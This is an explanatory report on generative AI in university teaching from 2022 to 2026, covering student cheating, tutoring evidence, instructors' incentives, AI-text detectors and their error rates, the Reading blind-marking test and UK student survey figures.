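# Generative AI in university teaching and assessment: cheating, tutoring and instructors' motivation, 2022 to 2026

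## Before November 2022: what coursework, grades and teaching rewards were for

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, computer code or images in response to a request in ordinary language. It reached students in large numbers after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free through a web browser. A student could now have the chatbot produce work such as an essay in their place (delegation), or ask it to explain a proof or set practice questions and still do the work alone (tutoring use). How much harm or good either did at universities depended on arrangements much older than the chatbot. Students did most of their coursework out of their instructors' sight, and instructors had fairly weak rewards for looking closely at it.

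### What coursework was for

One purpose of coursework is to make students practise. Carini, Kuh and Klein, who study student engagement, call it almost self-evident that students learn more of a subject the more they study it, and that they write and solve problems better the more they practise and get feedback. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, explains this in terms economists use for automation. In a factory or an office the output matters, and it makes little difference whether a person or a machine produced it. In a course, whoever performs the task gains the skill, and the essay itself has almost no value once the instructor has marked it.

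Marking gives students feedback on where an argument fails or a calculation goes wrong, and it shows the instructor what the class has not understood. It also produces a grade, which students use to choose a major, graduate programmes use to select applicants, and employers use to guess at skills they cannot observe. The grade signal is what these people can infer from a grade about the student's own ability.

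Instructors usually combined practice, feedback and certification in the same piece of work, because they reasonably worried that students would skip exercises that carried no marks. This is efficient, but a student who hands in someone else's essay gets the grade without the practice, and the instructor's comments go to a person who did not write the text.

Universities left much graded work unsupervised because supervising it all would have been expensive. This report divides graded work into supervised assessment, which students do under observation, as in an in-person exam or an oral, and take-home assessment, such as essays, problem sets and coding projects. The usual American rule of thumb, cited in Kuh's *How Are We Doing?* (1999), is two hours of study outside class for every hour in it, or about 30 hours a week for a full-time student with 15 hours of classes. The median enrolment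 was 98 in the 319 courses that Chirikov examined at a Texas university, all of which had more than 20 students. In a course of 98, a problem set that takes three hours would need 294 student-hours of supervised room time every week.

Cost was only one reason for coursework. Practice works better when students spread it over weeks than when they cram it into one sitting, and a research paper or a large program takes days of reading, drafting and revision, which don't fit into a two-hour exam. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026) point out in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI* that universities have relied on written assignments as evidence of learning since the mid-1800s. Doubts about who had done the work are nearly as old. Nineteenth-century correspondence courses faced them, and the term "degree mill", for an outfit that sells credentials with little or no teaching, dates from 1876.

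### Cheating before chatbots

Plagiarism and unauthorised help are easily confused. Plagiarism is presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own, without credit. Unauthorised help is assistance that the instructor has not allowed, and it may involve no copying. One university rule that Bertram Gallant and colleagues quote covers both by forbidding help and sources "not appropriately authorised or attributed". A student can fix a missing footnote by adding it, but if a roommate writes the problem set, no citation makes the work the student's own. Submitting an essay written by a chatbot is mainly a case of unauthorised help.

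Universities had built their defences chiefly against plagiarism. The internet made copying easy in the 1990s, and by 2005, according to Bertram Gallant and colleagues, research and practice dealt almost entirely with plagiarism, students' intentions and detection. The main tool was text-matching software, of which Turnitin is the best-known product. It compares a submission with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, marks the passages that overlap, and leaves the instructor to judge whether they are quotations, coincidences or theft. The method works on copied text and is useless against a newly written essay, because there is nothing for the essay to match. (The AI detectors of 2023 attempt something else, an estimate of whether a machine wrote the text.)

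Researchers use the term contract cheating for when a student gets a third party to complete an assignment and submits it for credit. Essay sellers advertised their work as "plagiarism free". By 2018 one set of 96 online sellers was charging about 32 US dollars per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills. Companies such as Chegg and Course Hero sold "study help", which included textbook solutions, past papers and answers on demand. Some students used these services to study, while others used them to get assignments done and live exam questions answered. Australia, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Ireland eventually passed laws against commercial contract cheating.

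The best available figures on how many students bought assignments come from surveys in which students report on themselves. Across 71 samples from 1978 to 2016, covering 54,514 students, 3.52% admitted buying an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. In 19 of the 71 samples, the question also covered work obtained in other ways, but the rates there were no different. The rise over time is statistically clear, though some of it probably reflects where the surveys took place, since most of the larger ones were in North America and many of the recent ones with high rates were elsewhere. Self-reports of other kinds of cheating also rose over the same decades.

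These numbers are more likely to be too low than too high. About 70% of the samples were made up of volunteers. The overall response rate, where it could be calculated, was 5.9%, and more than half of the surveys did not make clear to students that their answers were anonymous. Students who have paid for an essay have good reason to ignore such a survey. In 2015, Rigby and colleagues asked 90 British undergraduates to choose whether to buy an essay under eight combinations of price, quality and penalty. Half were willing in at least one case, and seven (7.8%) were willing in all of them. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the results suggest that a single-digit percentage of students were habitual buyers and that the behaviour of a much larger group depended on price and risk, both of which free chatbots would later lower.

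When universities moved exams online in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, students sat them at home with their phones beside them. They shared questions and answers in group chats during the exams and got solutions from the study-help sites in real time. Some universities bought proctoring software, which monitors students remotely during the test. It seems to have reduced cheating, but it drew complaints about privacy and its effects on students with disabilities.

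### What trials of human tutoring had shown

Hopes for AI as a tutor lean heavily on a number from 1984. In an essay called "The 2 Sigma Problem", Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, asserted that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers use it to compare studies that set different tests. The effect size is

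effect size = (average of the tutored group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD.

If tutored students average 65 points, the others average 60 and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33 SD. An effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile, while an effect of 2 SD would move the same student to the 98th.

Bloom's number came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, which the Education Next article *Two-Sigma Tutoring* revisits. Anania and Burke both ran randomised trials, assigning pupils to the different kinds of teaching by lot. This spreads ability, motivation and family background roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference on the final test must come from the teaching. The pupils, in grades 4, 5 and 8, studied probability or cartography for three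 weeks. The tutored groups did finish about two SD ahead of those taught as a whole class.

Unlike the whole-class pupils, tutored pupils who scored below 80% or 90% on a unit quiz also received corrections and took a new quiz. A third group had the extra quizzes and corrections without a tutor, and it finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class group. That leaves around 0.9 SD for the tutoring, and much of that is due to the test, which covered only three weeks of material that was new to everyone. In 1982 a meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, which averaged the results of 65 earlier tutoring studies, found an overall effect of 0.33 SD. The effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers had written themselves and 0.27 SD on broad standardised ones. Only one of the 65 studies reached two SD.

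Later reviews, with better trials, found similar effects. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reported an average of 0.37 SD across 96 studies, none of which found an effect as large as two SD. The peer-reviewed version covers 89 trials and gives 0.29 SD, the figure in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. The largest review, Kraft, Schueler and Falken's *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024), pooled 265 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.42 SD. Among large American programmes assessed with standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Bigger programmes tended to give each tutor more pupils and each pupil less time, and were often delivered less well.

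All of the trials in that last review took place in primary and secondary schools. There was much less evidence from universities, but one German trial tested tutoring there. Hardt, Nagler and Rincke (2022), in *Tutoring in (Online) Higher Education*, offered help in micro- and macroeconomics to second-semester students in the summer of 2021, when teaching was online. Of 714 invited students, 226 signed up, and a computer randomly assigned 145 of them to tutoring and 81 to a control group. The tutored students worked in groups of two or three on problem sets and old exams, which the control group could also download. Every other week, an older student joined each group on a 90-minute video call.

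The exams were in person, so the scores reflect what students could do without assistance. Tutored students scored 0.27 SD higher and earned about 4.8 credits in the two subjects, against 3.7 in the control group. Adding a student to the programme for a term cost about 60 euros. Tutored students' results in other courses did not change, which suggests that they learned economics rather than general study skills. The trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor's explanations from that of a weekly appointment with two other people, and its participants were volunteers. Even so, a sensible benchmark for any AI tutor at a university is roughly 0.3 SD on a test without assistance, for 60 euros, rather than two SD.

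VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies of actual tutoring sessions and describes a pattern of modelling, support and withdrawal. When students cannot solve a problem, the tutor works through it and explains each step. Once they can manage a little, the tutor lets them try, says whether a step is right and offers hints, then helps less as they improve. Tutors rarely diagnose a student's particular misconception, and students seldom ask searching questions (about three an hour in one set of typed sessions with medical students). Expert tutors explain less than novices and leave as much of the work as possible to the student. Too much prompting reduces both errors and learning. VanLehn adds that one class of tutoring software from before generative AI worked in much the same way and about equally well.

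### What rewarded instructors

Instructors who wanted to supervise more work, comment on drafts or sit with small groups had to find the time, and career incentives discouraged it. At research universities, promotion and tenure (a permanent post) depend heavily on publications. Kuh writes that graduate training and institutional rewards push academics to spend considerable time on research even when they would prefer to teach. He also points to the growing reliance on part-time staff, who have less time for office hours and for meeting students outside class. Short contracts probably make the problem worse, since a teacher who may be gone next year gains little from rebuilding a course.

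Student evaluations, the questionnaires students fill in about their teachers, gave instructors a reason to grade generously. Higher grades bring better evaluations, and evaluations count towards tenure. Chirikov lists both among the known causes of grades rising without any gain in learning. Other research he reviews finds that lenient grading makes students study less and leaves them worse prepared for later courses. Strict grading improved performance, but the instructor who tried it was personally worse off.

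Even so, instructors had a reward that no promotion committee hands out, the pleasure of seeing students get better at something. This pleasure is hard to measure, though Kuh's remark that many academics may prefer teaching to research suggests that it was real. An instructor who spends an evening writing comments can take pleasure in an improved second draft, provided the student wrote both drafts.

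Kuh calls the result of these weak rewards the "disengagement compact", a tacit bargain he sums up as "You leave me alone, and I'll leave you alone". The instructor asks for little reading and writing and gives at least a B. In exchange, the student makes no fuss about the class and does not ask for many meetings or comments. His evidence is a national survey of American undergraduates, with 25,606 respondents in the mid-1980s and 50,188 in the mid-1990s. Between the two periods, the share who spent at least 40 hours a week on their studies, classes included, fell by about 7 percentage points, while grades went up. At comprehensive colleges, the broad middle of the American system, the share with a B+ average or better rose from 31% to 40%.

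Kuh inferred the bargain; nobody observed instructors and students making it, and the two waves of the survey covered different colleges. One of his findings seems to contradict it. Outside the selective liberal arts colleges, the share of students who wrote ten or more papers a year rose by about 5 percentage points, which is odd if instructors were asking for less. However, fewer students spent five hours or more on a paper or regularly wrote a rough draft. This pattern is at least compatible with a bargain in which neither side looked too closely at the papers.

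### Separating a new cause from an old trend

Grades were already rising before 2022, so a later rise is by itself weak evidence that AI had an effect. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so researchers could not run a randomised trial of a whole university's access to it. Instead they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The affected group is usually AI-exposed courses, where grades depend largely on tasks that AI can do for the student, such as essays and code.

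Suppose the share of A grades rises from 40% to 50% in exposed courses after ChatGPT's release, and from 45% to 48% in other courses. The 3-point rise in the other courses is an estimate of whatever was lifting grades everywhere, such as lenient marking or better-prepared students. Subtracting it from the 10-point rise in exposed courses gives an estimated AI effect of 7 points. The groups' different starting levels don't matter because the estimate uses only the changes.

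The comparison assumes that grades in the two groups would have moved in parallel had ChatGPT never appeared, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers look at the years before 2022 to see whether the groups were already drifting apart. Even if they weren't, some other event could have affected one group more at the same time. The return from pandemic teaching to the classroom roughly coincided with ChatGPT's release, and it may have affected courses built on take-home work differently from courses built on exams. The estimate of 7 points could also be too low, because students in the comparison courses may have used AI too. If that raised their grades a little, AI caused some of the 3-point rise in those courses.

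## November 2022 to 2023: bans and AI detectors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, near the end of the autumn term, and within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users. Many instructors first encountered it while marking. Timothy Main, who teaches writing at Conestoga College in Canada, logged 57 academic integrity cases in his first-year course in one term of 2023, against about eight in each of the previous two terms. Gecker (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *College professors are in ‘full-on crisis mode’*, that about half of the 57 involved AI. The other half was more than three times the old total, so Main was probably also looking harder for cheating. Some cases were easy to spot because students had handed in answers containing the words "I am just an AI language model".

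The early chatbot was good at short explanations. Bill Hart-Davidson, an associate dean at Michigan State University, said, for example, that ChatGPT could explain the Krebs cycle (the reactions by which cells release energy from food) perfectly well in three sentences. It also wrote fluent essays, different each time, and enough working code to worry teachers of introductory programming. Its main weakness was that it made things up. Hart-Davidson suggested asking students to find the errors in a flawed description, and Main's colleagues rewrote their assignments around students' own experiences and opinions. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a list of what ChatGPT got wrong in spring 2023 is little use for designing assignments now.

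### Bans and blue books

In the best-known ban of that winter, New York City's public school system blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, though pupils could still use it on their own phones at home. Universities seldom went that far. According to the American Council on Education, an association of universities, many institutions left the choice to individual instructors. Michigan State offered its staff a small set of statements to adapt for their syllabi.

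Bans therefore varied from course to course. Main's department planned to put a strict ban in every assignment and syllabus for its first-year writing course, but a student in that course could also take a class that allowed the chatbot. Blanket bans stayed rare. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, collected 55 policy documents, most from universities, and found only four that forbid AI by default.

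Other instructors went back to paper. Bonnie MacKellar, who teaches computer science at St. John's University in New York, planned to have her introductory students write code by hand and to make paper exams count for more of the grade. Colleagues in the humanities told her they were returning to "blue books", the thin booklets American students use for written exams. Ronan Takizawa, a second-year student at Colorado College, thought paper exams would make students learn the material, since most of them lacked the discipline to avoid using ChatGPT.

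Students cannot write a research paper in an exam, though, and some instructors instead asked for drafts and editing histories, which take time to read. With software that could recognise AI text, universities could have avoided this choice by keeping take-home assessment and checking it afterwards, as they already did for plagiarism.

### How a detector works

A newly generated essay has no source to match, so an AI detector can use only the essay's wording. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, and others are trained on examples.

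Predictability is a natural thing to measure because a language model writes by predicting. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks one, usually a likely one. A detector runs a finished essay through such a model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. It then averages the results:

entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | all the words before it)

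Here N is the number of words, and the sum runs over all of them. (Models actually work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) Suppose a text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the three terms are 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2. Perplexity, the figure that most discussions of detectors mention, is 2 raised to the power of this average, or 2² = 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A detector of this kind treats low perplexity, which means predictable text, as a sign that a machine wrote it.

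*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the entropy of Czech texts. Published prose averaged 3.30 and chatbot prose written to match it averaged 2.14, with a spread of only about 0.3 within each group, so the two groups hardly overlap. But thesis abstracts that students wrote in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. Academic abstracts are formulaic, and formulaic human writing can have entropy nearly as low as a chatbot's. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within a text.

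The second family consists of trained classifiers. The developer collects texts by people, has language models write on the same topics, and trains a neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network learns whatever patterns of vocabulary and phrasing separate them, so it can be badly wrong, with high confidence, on writing unlike anything in its training data.

Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged, but lets more AI text through. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) recommend first deciding how many false accusations are tolerable, say one in 200 human texts, and setting the threshold to match. A claim that a detector "catches 95% of AI text" means little without the false positive rate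 at the same threshold.

### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released its own classifier on 31 January 2023. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had set the threshold cautiously, but that in a set of difficult English examples the tool still wrongly flagged 9% of human-written texts and caught only 26% of AI-written ones. The tool was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and OpenAI advised against using it on code or in languages other than English. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

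Turnitin, whose text-matching software universities already used, switched on an AI detector on 4 April 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), instructors ran 38 million submissions through it in about six weeks, and it rated 3.5% of them as at least 80% AI-written. That is about 1.3 million submissions, though the figure is based on the detector's ratings, not confirmed cases of AI writing.

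Turnitin reported a false positive rate below 1% for documents that it scored as more than 20% AI, and said that a check on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT had confirmed the figure. Its rate for single sentences was 4%, which matters to an instructor reading the highlighted lines one by one. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* counts only fully human-written text labelled as AI as a false positive. Flagging an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished therefore doesn't count as an error, even if the instructor allows polishing.

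The study that did most to damage confidence in detectors came out the same spring. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 5% of the American essays and 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

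Liang and colleagues blamed predictability. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, and more common ones, which lowers perplexity. To test this, they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the average false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered the rate. The samples were small, and adults taking a language test differ from American 13-year-olds in more than their first language. The vocabulary experiment still makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to topic or age, at least for the detectors of early 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

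Later work has narrowed the finding. Al Ali and colleagues re-measured the 2023 essays with a newer model and again found the TOEFL group more predictable. In Czech they found the reverse, because learners of Czech make many grammatical errors, which make a text less predictable. None of the three kinds of detector they tested showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. Newer classifiers also seem to work without perplexity, which removes the mechanism that Liang and colleagues identified.

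### What a flag is worth

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written essays it flags, which differs from the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector correctly flags 80% of them, or 160. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 8 of the 800 human-written essays, so 8 of its 168 flags are wrong, or about 5%. At a rate of 5%, it flags 40 human-written essays, so one in five of its 200 flags is wrong.

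OpenAI reported that its classifier flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 essays were written by AI, it would have flagged 52 AI essays and 72 honest ones, so most of the flagged students would have done nothing wrong.

The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written also depends on how many students cheat, which the instructor does not know. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 16 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so more than a third of its flags are false. The *Advisory*, guidance from Mount Royal University in Canada, makes this its main objection. With a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, the chance that a flagged paper is AI-generated can be below 50% or above 95%, depending on how common AI use is in the class.

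Students also hand in more than one essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, an honest student who submits 20 essays over a degree has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false flag. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because detectors react to style and a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. In that case fewer than 18% of honest students ever get a flag, but some get several, and an instructor may take a second flag as confirmation of the first.

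### Accuracy by 2026

Most of the evidence that people still cite against detectors is old. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British think tank HEPI, cites one test in which detectors identified only 39.5% of unmodified AI texts and another that found no tool reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. Jabarian and Imas had already dismissed the second test in 2025 as a study of antiquated techniques.

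One study tested detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, novels and reviews, and on AI counterparts of each. On medium and long texts, the three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) wrongly flagged 1% or less of the human texts. An older open-source classifier flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre. The test included no student essays, and it used the thresholds that worked best on these same texts, which makes the tools look more accurate.

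The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026, using their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, nearly all of them fiction. All three caught almost every AI passage that came from a simple request, but they missed 10% to 18% of those in which the model had imitated a particular author. The human passages were by established writers, whose prose may be easier to recognise as human than a first-year student's.

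The closest thing to a test on students is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which used applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8%, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag over twenty essays would be about 3% with GPTZero and 1% with Pangram, rather than 18%. These figures hold only at strict settings. At GPTZero's loosest setting, the rate per essay was about ten times as high.

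*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, mostly research tools in their default configuration, on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. After professional editors improved the English, some detectors became more likely to classify the same manuscript as AI-written and others less likely. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. An instructor who uses the first free detector they find could be using one at either extreme. Trying several makes a false flag more likely, since each tool adds its own.

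For the better detectors, missed AI text is now a larger problem than wrongly flagged human text, and the miss rate changes with each new model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human originals, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in 2026. The researchers also trained their own detectors, which mostly kept working on new models but failed on a few whose vocabulary differed sharply from that of their predecessors. A detector that a university checked in September may therefore be much less effective by November, without any notice to the university.

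AI detectors are least accurate on text written partly by a person and partly by AI. A researcher at Central Queensland University ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, and the software flagged none of the wholly human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin's estimates of the share of AI text were often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI text and consistently too low for those with 70% or more.

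Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found a similar weakness in abstracts of published papers. Two commercial detectors flagged none of the human-written originals from 2013 to 2015. They flagged between 38% and 80% of existing abstracts whose prose a language model had rewritten, depending on the tool and the period. Some instructors would count this rewriting as misuse, because the prompt asked for more than a grammar check. But the detectors were responding to the wording, which cannot show whose ideas the abstract contains.

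### Accusations, appeals and cancellations

False accusations began almost at once. In spring 2023 a professor at Texas A&M accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on its final assignments, and most of the students later cleared their names. Nathan LeVang, a student at Arizona State University, started running his own essays through a detector before submitting them. When it flagged some paragraphs of a 2,000-word essay as mostly AI-written, he rewrote them, although he had written every word himself.

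Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator once they have exhausted their university's own procedures. HEPI describes a case from July 2025 in which Turnitin flagged an international student's work and the university did not show the student the evidence before an oral examination on it. Turnitin's chief product officer has acknowledged that its scores should not be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings, but HEPI maintains that in British universities they often are. Few complaints reach an adjudicator, and those that do are unrepresentative, so they cannot show how often universities rely on the scores alone.

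Washington State University reported, in a figure cited by Mount Royal University, that its review board dismissed 33% of cases of alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 because a detector's result was the only evidence. The university did not allow a finding on that basis alone, but instructors kept bringing such cases. Some of the students may well have used AI, so the 33% is not a count of false accusations.

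Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detection in 2023 after concluding that it would have wrongly flagged hundreds of papers in a single academic year. Several other major universities did the same. Washington State cancelled it as of February 2026.

Official advice has moved the same way. *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O’Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025), the evidence review for Ireland's Higher Education Authority, endorses the view of the Irish government's AI advisory council that detection tools "cannot and will not provide a reliable solution". Of Ansari's 55 documents, 32 don't mention detectors. Of the other 23, 16 reject them, five accept a score as one indicator among others, one requires their use, and one prefers locked-down exam conditions. The sample is heavily British, with nine documents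 from King's College London alone, and Ansari coded it without a second reader.

### Screening, deterrence and proof

The case for detectors is stronger in 2026 than these policies suggest. A good commercial detector rarely flags text written entirely by a person, and it catches most essays copied straight from a chatbot. An instructor with a hundred essays cannot question every student closely, and a flag helps them decide whom to talk to first. Without detectors, instructors still suspect students, but they rely on hunches, and people are much worse than the better tools at recognizing AI text.

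A detector should also deter some students from cheating if many of them weigh the risk first, as Rigby and colleagues' survey suggested. Isley and colleagues' master's programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used AI, but it never screened the essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero judged to be mainly AI-written. This is suggestive evidence at most that screening would deter applicants, because there was no comparison programme that did screen. Students who believe they might be caught may also just disguise the text better.

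Detectors are a weaker deterrent if students can disguise AI text. Studies disagree on how well detectors catch AI text that another tool has reworded, and results vary with the detector and the tool. Where rewording works, detectors mainly flag students who were careless or who used AI to polish their own draft and saw no reason to hide it.

Even an accurate detector's score should not be treated as proof. With text-matching software, the instructor can put the source beside the essay, and the student can explain the overlap. A detector's score gives the student no specific evidence to respond to, and the instructor cannot turn it into a probability of guilt without knowing how many in the class cheated. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) call the commercial tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Karr and colleagues would allow a score as one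 input to a review that also covers drafts, revision history and the student's own account of the work. That is fairer, but staff would have to find time for 168 such reviews in the class of 1,000 essays.

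## 2023 to 2024: how many students cheated with AI, and how many were caught

Freeman (2024), in *Provide or punish?*, reported a poll of 1,250 UK undergraduates for the think tank HEPI. It found that 53% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, but only 5% had put AI text into it without editing it themselves. Freeman concluded that universities had so far prevented an epidemic of AI-based cheating. Most students (65%) believed that their university could tell whether AI had produced a piece of work, but a misconduct review begins only when somebody suspects an essay. By early 2024, researchers at the University of Reading had tested whether markers could recognise AI work, though they did not publish the results until June.

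### The Reading blind test

In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for exams in the psychology degree at their own university, Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The university's IT staff created accounts for 33 invented students. The researchers used these to submit 63 scripts across five modules, from the first year to the last, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students.

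Students took these exams at home and could consult notes, books and the internet, but not AI. Three modules asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each within two and a half hours. The other two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a fixed prompt that set a length and asked for citations, deleted any reference list it added, and submitted the rest unedited. When two invented students had to answer the same question, the researchers generated a new reply for the second. They discarded no answers, so the results do not depend on picking the best attempt.

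The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students, and they marked anonymously. The university treated the exercise as quality assurance, so the researchers did not need the markers' consent, and they told them only afterwards. ChatGPT was in the news daily, though, and the department had advised markers to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, relied on material the module had not taught, or cited references with no connection to the claim. A few ran suspicious answers through online detectors or put the exam question to ChatGPT themselves.

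The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were short-answer scripts. None of the 17 essays was flagged, although only the essays went through text-matching software, which cannot detect newly written text.

The AI scripts also scored higher than the real students' scripts, by just over half a degree class on average. A British degree class is about ten percentage points wide. In one first-year module the gap was close to a full class. Only 16% of student scripts scored above the median AI script for their module.

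The study's most quoted number, 83.4%, comes from comparing groups of scripts. Scarfe and colleagues randomly drew as many student scripts from each module as there were AI scripts, compared the two groups' median marks, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI group had the higher median in 83.4% of the draws overall. The chance that a single AI script outscores a single student's is lower, because group medians vary much less than single marks. The overall figure also combines four modules where the AI group nearly always came out ahead with a fifth, a final-year essay module, where it did so in only 19% of draws. Scarfe and colleagues mention that the AI of the time struggled with abstract reasoning, a weakness they expected to fade, but they had submitted only three AI scripts to that module, too few to draw a conclusion.

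### What the Reading test cannot show

"Undetected" means that no marker reported the script. Some markers may have suspected AI use but not reported it, because reporting takes time and AI use is hard to prove. The study cannot distinguish them from markers who noticed nothing. The exam systems also had no built-in AI detector. The better commercial detectors of 2026 catch nearly all unedited chatbot text, so the 94% applies only to unaided markers. With only 63 scripts, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

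The published counts cover only flags on the AI scripts, so they don't show how reliable a flag was. Though flags were rare, a flag would be good evidence of AI use if markers flagged almost none of the real students' scripts, but no evidence if they flagged 6% of those too.

Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the 1,134 real scripts also involved AI. They suggest that students may have edited the AI's answers and made them worse, which would explain why widespread AI use didn't close the gap in marks, but the data can't confirm this. If some of the best student scripts were AI-written, the true gap between GPT-4 and unaided students was larger than the measured gap.

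The 6% detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low for real cheating in exams like these, at least when markers work unaided. The AI answers were unedited text from a single prompt, which is the easiest kind to spot. A student with eight hours would have time to cut the stock phrases and add an example from the lectures.

The test did not measure how many students cheat. Scarfe and colleagues suspected that cheating was common, and cited a freedom-of-information disclosure by the University of Glasgow that its network had logged more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023. But one student can make many connections, and staff use the network too. The other way to estimate how many students cheat is to ask them.

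### What students say they do

Surveys ask students whether they use AI at all, whether they use it for graded work, and whether they have handed in AI-written text as their own. Press reports often treat these three questions as one. Most of the use that the first two questions pick up is tutoring or help with reading, and only the third question comes close to measuring cheating.

HEPI has asked all three questions in three successive years. The poll in *Provide or punish?* went out through UCAS, the UK's university admissions service. The polling company Savanta surveyed full-time undergraduates for the later two, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). HEPI gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each poll.

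| UK undergraduates | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number polled | 1,250 | 1,041 | 1,054 |
| Used any AI tool | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Used generative AI to prepare assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Put AI text into assessed work after editing it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Consider it acceptable to put AI text in directly | 3% | 6% | 15% |

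The row for any AI tool is the least informative because it includes translation software and grammar checkers, and because the question changed after the first year from use "since beginning your studies" to use in the current academic year. The row for assessed work is more comparable across years. It rose from about half of students to nearly all in two years, but the most common use it includes, at 61% in the latest poll, is asking an AI to explain a concept.

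The row for AI text put directly into assessed work matters most for integrity. The rise from 3% to 12% is too large for sampling error to explain, but part of it comes from HEPI asking whether students have *ever* done this. None of the students polled in November 2023 had had ChatGPT for more than a year. By December 2025, third-year students had had it for their whole degree, so the share who had ever done this would rise even if the yearly rate stayed the same. The question also doesn't distinguish a student who once pasted in a paragraph from one who delegates every essay. In 2025, 8% of students had put AI text into their work without editing it. The 18% sometimes quoted for that year comes from Freeman's summary, which describes it as the share who put AI text "directly" into their work, but it is the share who had used a digital tool to edit the text first.

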